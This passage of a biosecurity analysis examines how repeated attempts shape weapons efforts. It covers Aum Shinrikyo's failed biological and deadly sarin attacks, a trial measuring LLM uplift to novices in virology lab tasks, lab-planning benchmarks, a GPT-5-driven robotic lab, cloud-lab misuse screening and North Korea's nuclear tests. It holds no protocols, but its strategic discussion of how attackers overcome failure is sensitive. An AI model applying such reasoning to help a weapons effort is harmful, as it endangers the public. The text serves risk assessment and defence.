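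Physical failures can also be hard to interpret. Suppose a procedure has two faults, either of which ruins the result. If a worker corrects one, the procedure still fails, and the worker may undo the correction because it didn't seem to help. A programmer in the same position often gets an error message that points to the second fault. Even routine biology involves "failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations", according to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*.

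### Aum Shinrikyo's attempts, 1990 to 1995

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult that failed repeatedly to make biological weapons and then killed people with a chemical one. It began as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, studied its weapons programmes through interviews and correspondence with former leaders. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, draws on that study, having worked on its early stages, and gives most of this chronology:

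- **Early 1990.** After a humiliating election defeat, the cult released what it hoped was botulinum toxin near several targets. Nobody appears to have fallen ill, and the authorities noticed nothing.
- **Autumn 1990.** Police arrested three leaders for fraud in a land purchase. The cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities.
- **1992 and 1993.** The cult resumed its biological work, this time with anthrax, but its releases apparently harmed no one. It then tried botulinum toxin again and failed again.
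- **1994.** An attack with the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto killed eight people.
- **1995.** A sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured more than 6,000, according to Fox News.

The cult pursued chemical and biological weapons at the same time, and its chemical programme eventually replaced the biological one. It had the resources to fail many times. It spent millions of dollars on these weapons, and the head of its biological work had studied virology at doctoral level.

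The cult also had evidence that its first biological product didn't work. Mice exposed to the product showed no effects, and a member who fell into a tank of it nearly drowned but did not become ill. The cult used the product anyway, so the evidence did not help it. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), an article on the website of the think tank that published Danzig's study, adds that senior members often exaggerated their progress to please the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara.

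Bleek thinks both biological efforts most likely failed because the cult never obtained an organism that could cause serious harm. If so, repeating the later steps achieved nothing, because the cult never corrected an error at the first. The researchers could not establish the cause for certain, even with access to the people involved.

Fear of leaving traces may have contributed. The cult avoided legitimate suppliers, presumably because investigators could have traced an order after an attack. The possibility of an investigation can therefore lower an actor's *p*, even if none takes place.

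The people making the product were also safe from it because it was harmless. Several members accidentally exposed themselves and reported no ill effects. Bleek thinks that if the cult had produced a working agent, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves to that too. The danger to people doing this kind of work can be low while every attempt fails and rise sharply once attempts begin to succeed.

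### Time to try again

Danzig and colleagues, as quoted by Fox News, conclude that "Terrorists need time; time will be used for trial and error." They add that trial and error carries risks for the group and, in Aum's case, provoked disruption. But Aum still found a way to make a weapon, and they expect other groups to do the same.

The police gave the cult much of the time it needed. According to CNAS, the study found that law enforcement's pursuit of the cult was "remarkably lax", but that occasional police action was highly disruptive and led the cult to shelve its weapons programmes several times. The 1990 arrests were unrelated to weapons, and the police did not know that the cult was building chemical facilities on the land. But the cult misread the arrests and stopped its biological work for more than a year. Danzig called paranoia an important source of disruption in such programmes.

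A pause of this kind reduces the number of attempts without ending the campaign. Suppose each attempt takes six months and has a 10% chance of success. A group with five undisturbed years can make ten attempts, which gives it a 65% chance of at least one success. If a police scare stops work for 18 months, the group can make seven attempts, and the chance falls to 52%.

The police also missed a chance to discover the programme while the attempts were still failing. In 1993, neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the anthrax releases, and officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Bleek argues that the lack of consequences emboldened the cult, and that a firm response to early, smaller offences may make later, more serious ones less likely.

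### Russian roulette or an empty gun?

Danzig compared the danger to Russian roulette. A group can keep firing blanks, he said, "and then one of the chambers turns out to be loaded." With one bullet in six chambers and a spin before every trigger pull, the chance that the bullet has fired passes 50% on the fourth pull.

The comparison assumes that at least one chamber is loaded. If the cult's organisms were harmless, *p* was zero for those attacks, and repeating them would never have worked. Aum succeeded after switching to another kind of weapon. Persistence helped because it gave the cult time to change methods as well as repeat them.

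Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, drew a more reassuring lesson from the biological failures. He inferred that such attacks may be far more difficult than some accounts had suggested, because Aum could not make a biological weapon capable of mass casualties despite its impressive resources, dedicated people and strong motivation. He also thought that a paranoid and fantasy-prone cult was a poor setting for scientific judgement.

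Bleek agrees that the task is harder than people often claim. Correcting the first error would not have been enough, because the cult would have faced several other obstacles even if it had started with a dangerous organism. But he attributes the failures as much to the cult's bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and a more competent group might do better.

Danzig and Rosenau disagree less than they seem to, because Rosenau was writing about biological weapons, while Danzig was considering a persistent group that could switch between kinds of weapon. Danzig and colleagues think biological weapons are probably much harder for terrorists than chemical ones. Their rule of thumb is that makers of conventional bombs need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. If each attempt took that long, a group with one undisturbed year could try a chemical method many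 times but a biological one only a few times.

One group's history is not enough to estimate how often persistence succeeds. Aum is well known because it eventually killed people, and groups that gave up after their first failures may have left little record.

### 153 novices with unlimited attempts

In a laboratory trial, researchers can count the failures that are missing from the historical record. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. They worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together represented the main skills needed to make a virus.

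The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Participants could make as many attempts as they liked. The table shows how many people completed each task and the median number of attempts they needed.

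| Task | Completed with AI | Completed with internet only | Median attempts with AI | Median attempts with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 5 | 8 |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 3 | 4 |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 2 | 2 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 2 | 2 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 2 | 2 |

Staff scored each submitted sample without knowing which group it came from. If each sample counted as one attempt, the numbers exclude work that failed before there was a sample to submit. Growing cells required three good samples in a row, so a median of three attempts would mean that the typical successful AI user never submitted a bad sample.

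On the last three tasks, few people succeeded, and those who did usually needed only two attempts. If all participants had the same low *p*, we would expect many to succeed after a long series of failures. Perhaps instead some could do the task and most could not, or most ran out of time before making many attempts.

Time was short, and unlimited attempts help little when there is time for only a few. Half of the internet group had succeeded at growing cells by day 45 of about 53, and half of the AI group by day 31. Participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce a virus, so someone who finished on day 45 had about a week left.

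The small number of successes also makes the main result inconclusive. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks.

A later analysis, not planned in advance, pooled the results from all five tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling.

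### Did AI help the novices persist or fix mistakes?

The trial gives little sign that AI made people more persistent. In each group, 64 people met the attendance requirement, and the two groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration. But AI users got further through the tasks on average and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps Hong and colleagues tracked, which suggests that AI helped them start and get past early obstacles.

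The evidence on correcting mistakes is weaker. AI users ordered their first materials sooner but were about as likely as the internet group to order the right ones. Those who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a hand movement that is hard to describe.

Another reason was that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, as Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found when they examined the participants' conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* A novice who follows the same wrong advice on every attempt gains nothing from retrying, and may blame their own technique. They also report that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. This could raise *p* for a novice today, but more accurate advice doesn't show how much more often the lab work would succeed.

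The trial's conditions were easier than those of an actual weapons programme in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and no one had to hide. They also separated the tasks, so nobody had to combine them into a complete process. But participants couldn't consult an expert, study at home or continue beyond eight weeks. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

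### Choosing the next experiment

When attempts are slow, choosing well what to try next can save months. In the earlier example with one right plan among ten, if each attempt took two weeks, crossing off each failed plan would save nine weeks on average.

Current AI models aren't reliable at this choice. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested them on 20 decisions from real drug-discovery and genomics laboratories. Each model received the records available at the time and had to commit to a next step, which the researchers graded on 20 to 22 criteria. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%.

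The models interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Their responses to one-sentence hints suggested that they had the necessary knowledge but failed to use it. An expert who can supply such a hint could therefore get much more from the same model than a novice. The scores may understate the models' ability, because the grading criteria follow each laboratory's decision and another choice might sometimes have worked too.

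Other 2026 evidence suggests that AI helps less in the lab than elsewhere in science. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT came to this conclusion, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. In a survey of 300 industry leaders, 1% saw AI delivering value in the laboratory, compared with 54% for regulatory documents, according to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices only on computer-based biology tasks, so it cannot show whether AI helps with physical attempts.

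### When robots make the attempts

Automation can make some physical attempts almost as easy to repeat as computer runs. In an experiment by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 designed recipes for producing a protein without living cells. Robots in Ginkgo's laboratory tested the recipes, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the system tested more than 36,000 recipes in six rounds.

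The team's preprint, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues), gives a lower count of 29,527 recipes in six months, or about 160 a day. The team's best recipe produced the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

Each plate held 78 recipes, with four copies of each, and the reactions normally ran for 20 hours. At a *p* of 1%, a 95% chance of success requires 299 attempts, which would fit on four plates. The search could take a few days instead of the 11 years it would take at two weeks per attempt, if the step is small enough for a plate and a machine can measure the result.

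Attempts at this task were unusually easy to check because the protein glows, so an instrument can measure how much of it each recipe produced. Even so, results from copies of the same recipe at first varied by more than 40% on some plates. Typical variation fell to 17% only after staff changed how they prepared the ingredients.

Results on the small plates also didn't always match results at a larger scale. Of the six top recipes that Smith and colleagues list, the one with the lowest cost in larger tubes had the lowest yield on the plates. Someone who relied only on the quick plate test could have discarded the recipe they wanted.

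People still did much of the work. They chose the problem and set the limits of the search (Buntz, 2026, *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*). The largest improvement came when the team gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. Ginkgo's staff improved two main ingredients at about the same time, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from GPT-5.

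The experiment covered one protein and one production system, and OpenAI says the laboratory work still needed experienced operators. As of June, the paper had not gone through peer review, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026).

Customers can now use such equipment without owning it. Ginkgo launched a commercial Cloud Lab in March 2026, and R&D World reports that scientists can describe an experiment in plain language and immediately receive a price. The company must still agree to do the work, and it receives the instructions for every attempt, which a person working alone would not have to show anyone.

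That gives the laboratory a chance to stop a dangerous campaign, but only if it screens for misuse. In the GPT-5 experiment, automatic checks tested whether each design was scientifically valid and whether the robots could carry it out. A design could pass both checks and still be dangerous. To screen for misuse, a laboratory would also have to consider who the customer is and what the experiment could produce. Reviewing a customer's orders together could reveal a purpose that isn't clear from any single order. OpenAI acknowledges that the results may have implications for biosecurity, which it assesses under its safety framework.

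Robots therefore help most with steps that are small, safe to repeat and easy to measure. They help less when an actor is struggling to obtain a restricted material or can only find out whether the result works by using it.

### A weak nuclear test and a second attempt

A state may be able to keep trying after a failure that other countries detect. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006. Foreign seismic stations detected the explosion, and American analysts found radioactive debris in air samples. US intelligence estimated its force at less than a kiloton (the equivalent of 1,000 tons of TNT), while North Korea had reportedly told China to expect about four kilotons.

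The United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions within a week, but North Korea tested again on 25 May 2009. US intelligence estimated the yield of that test at a few kilotons. North Korea had carried out four more tests by the end of September 2017.

North Korea's first test produced a weak nuclear explosion, but its engineers could learn from it. The second test came more than two and a half years later. The reasons for the delay were not only technical, because North Korea spent part of that time negotiating over its nuclear programme.

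Detection was almost certain in this case, but *q* stayed low because no foreign government could arrest the people responsible or close the test site without risking a war. Aum's leaders had no such protection, and three arrests over a land purchase led them to dismantle their facilities.
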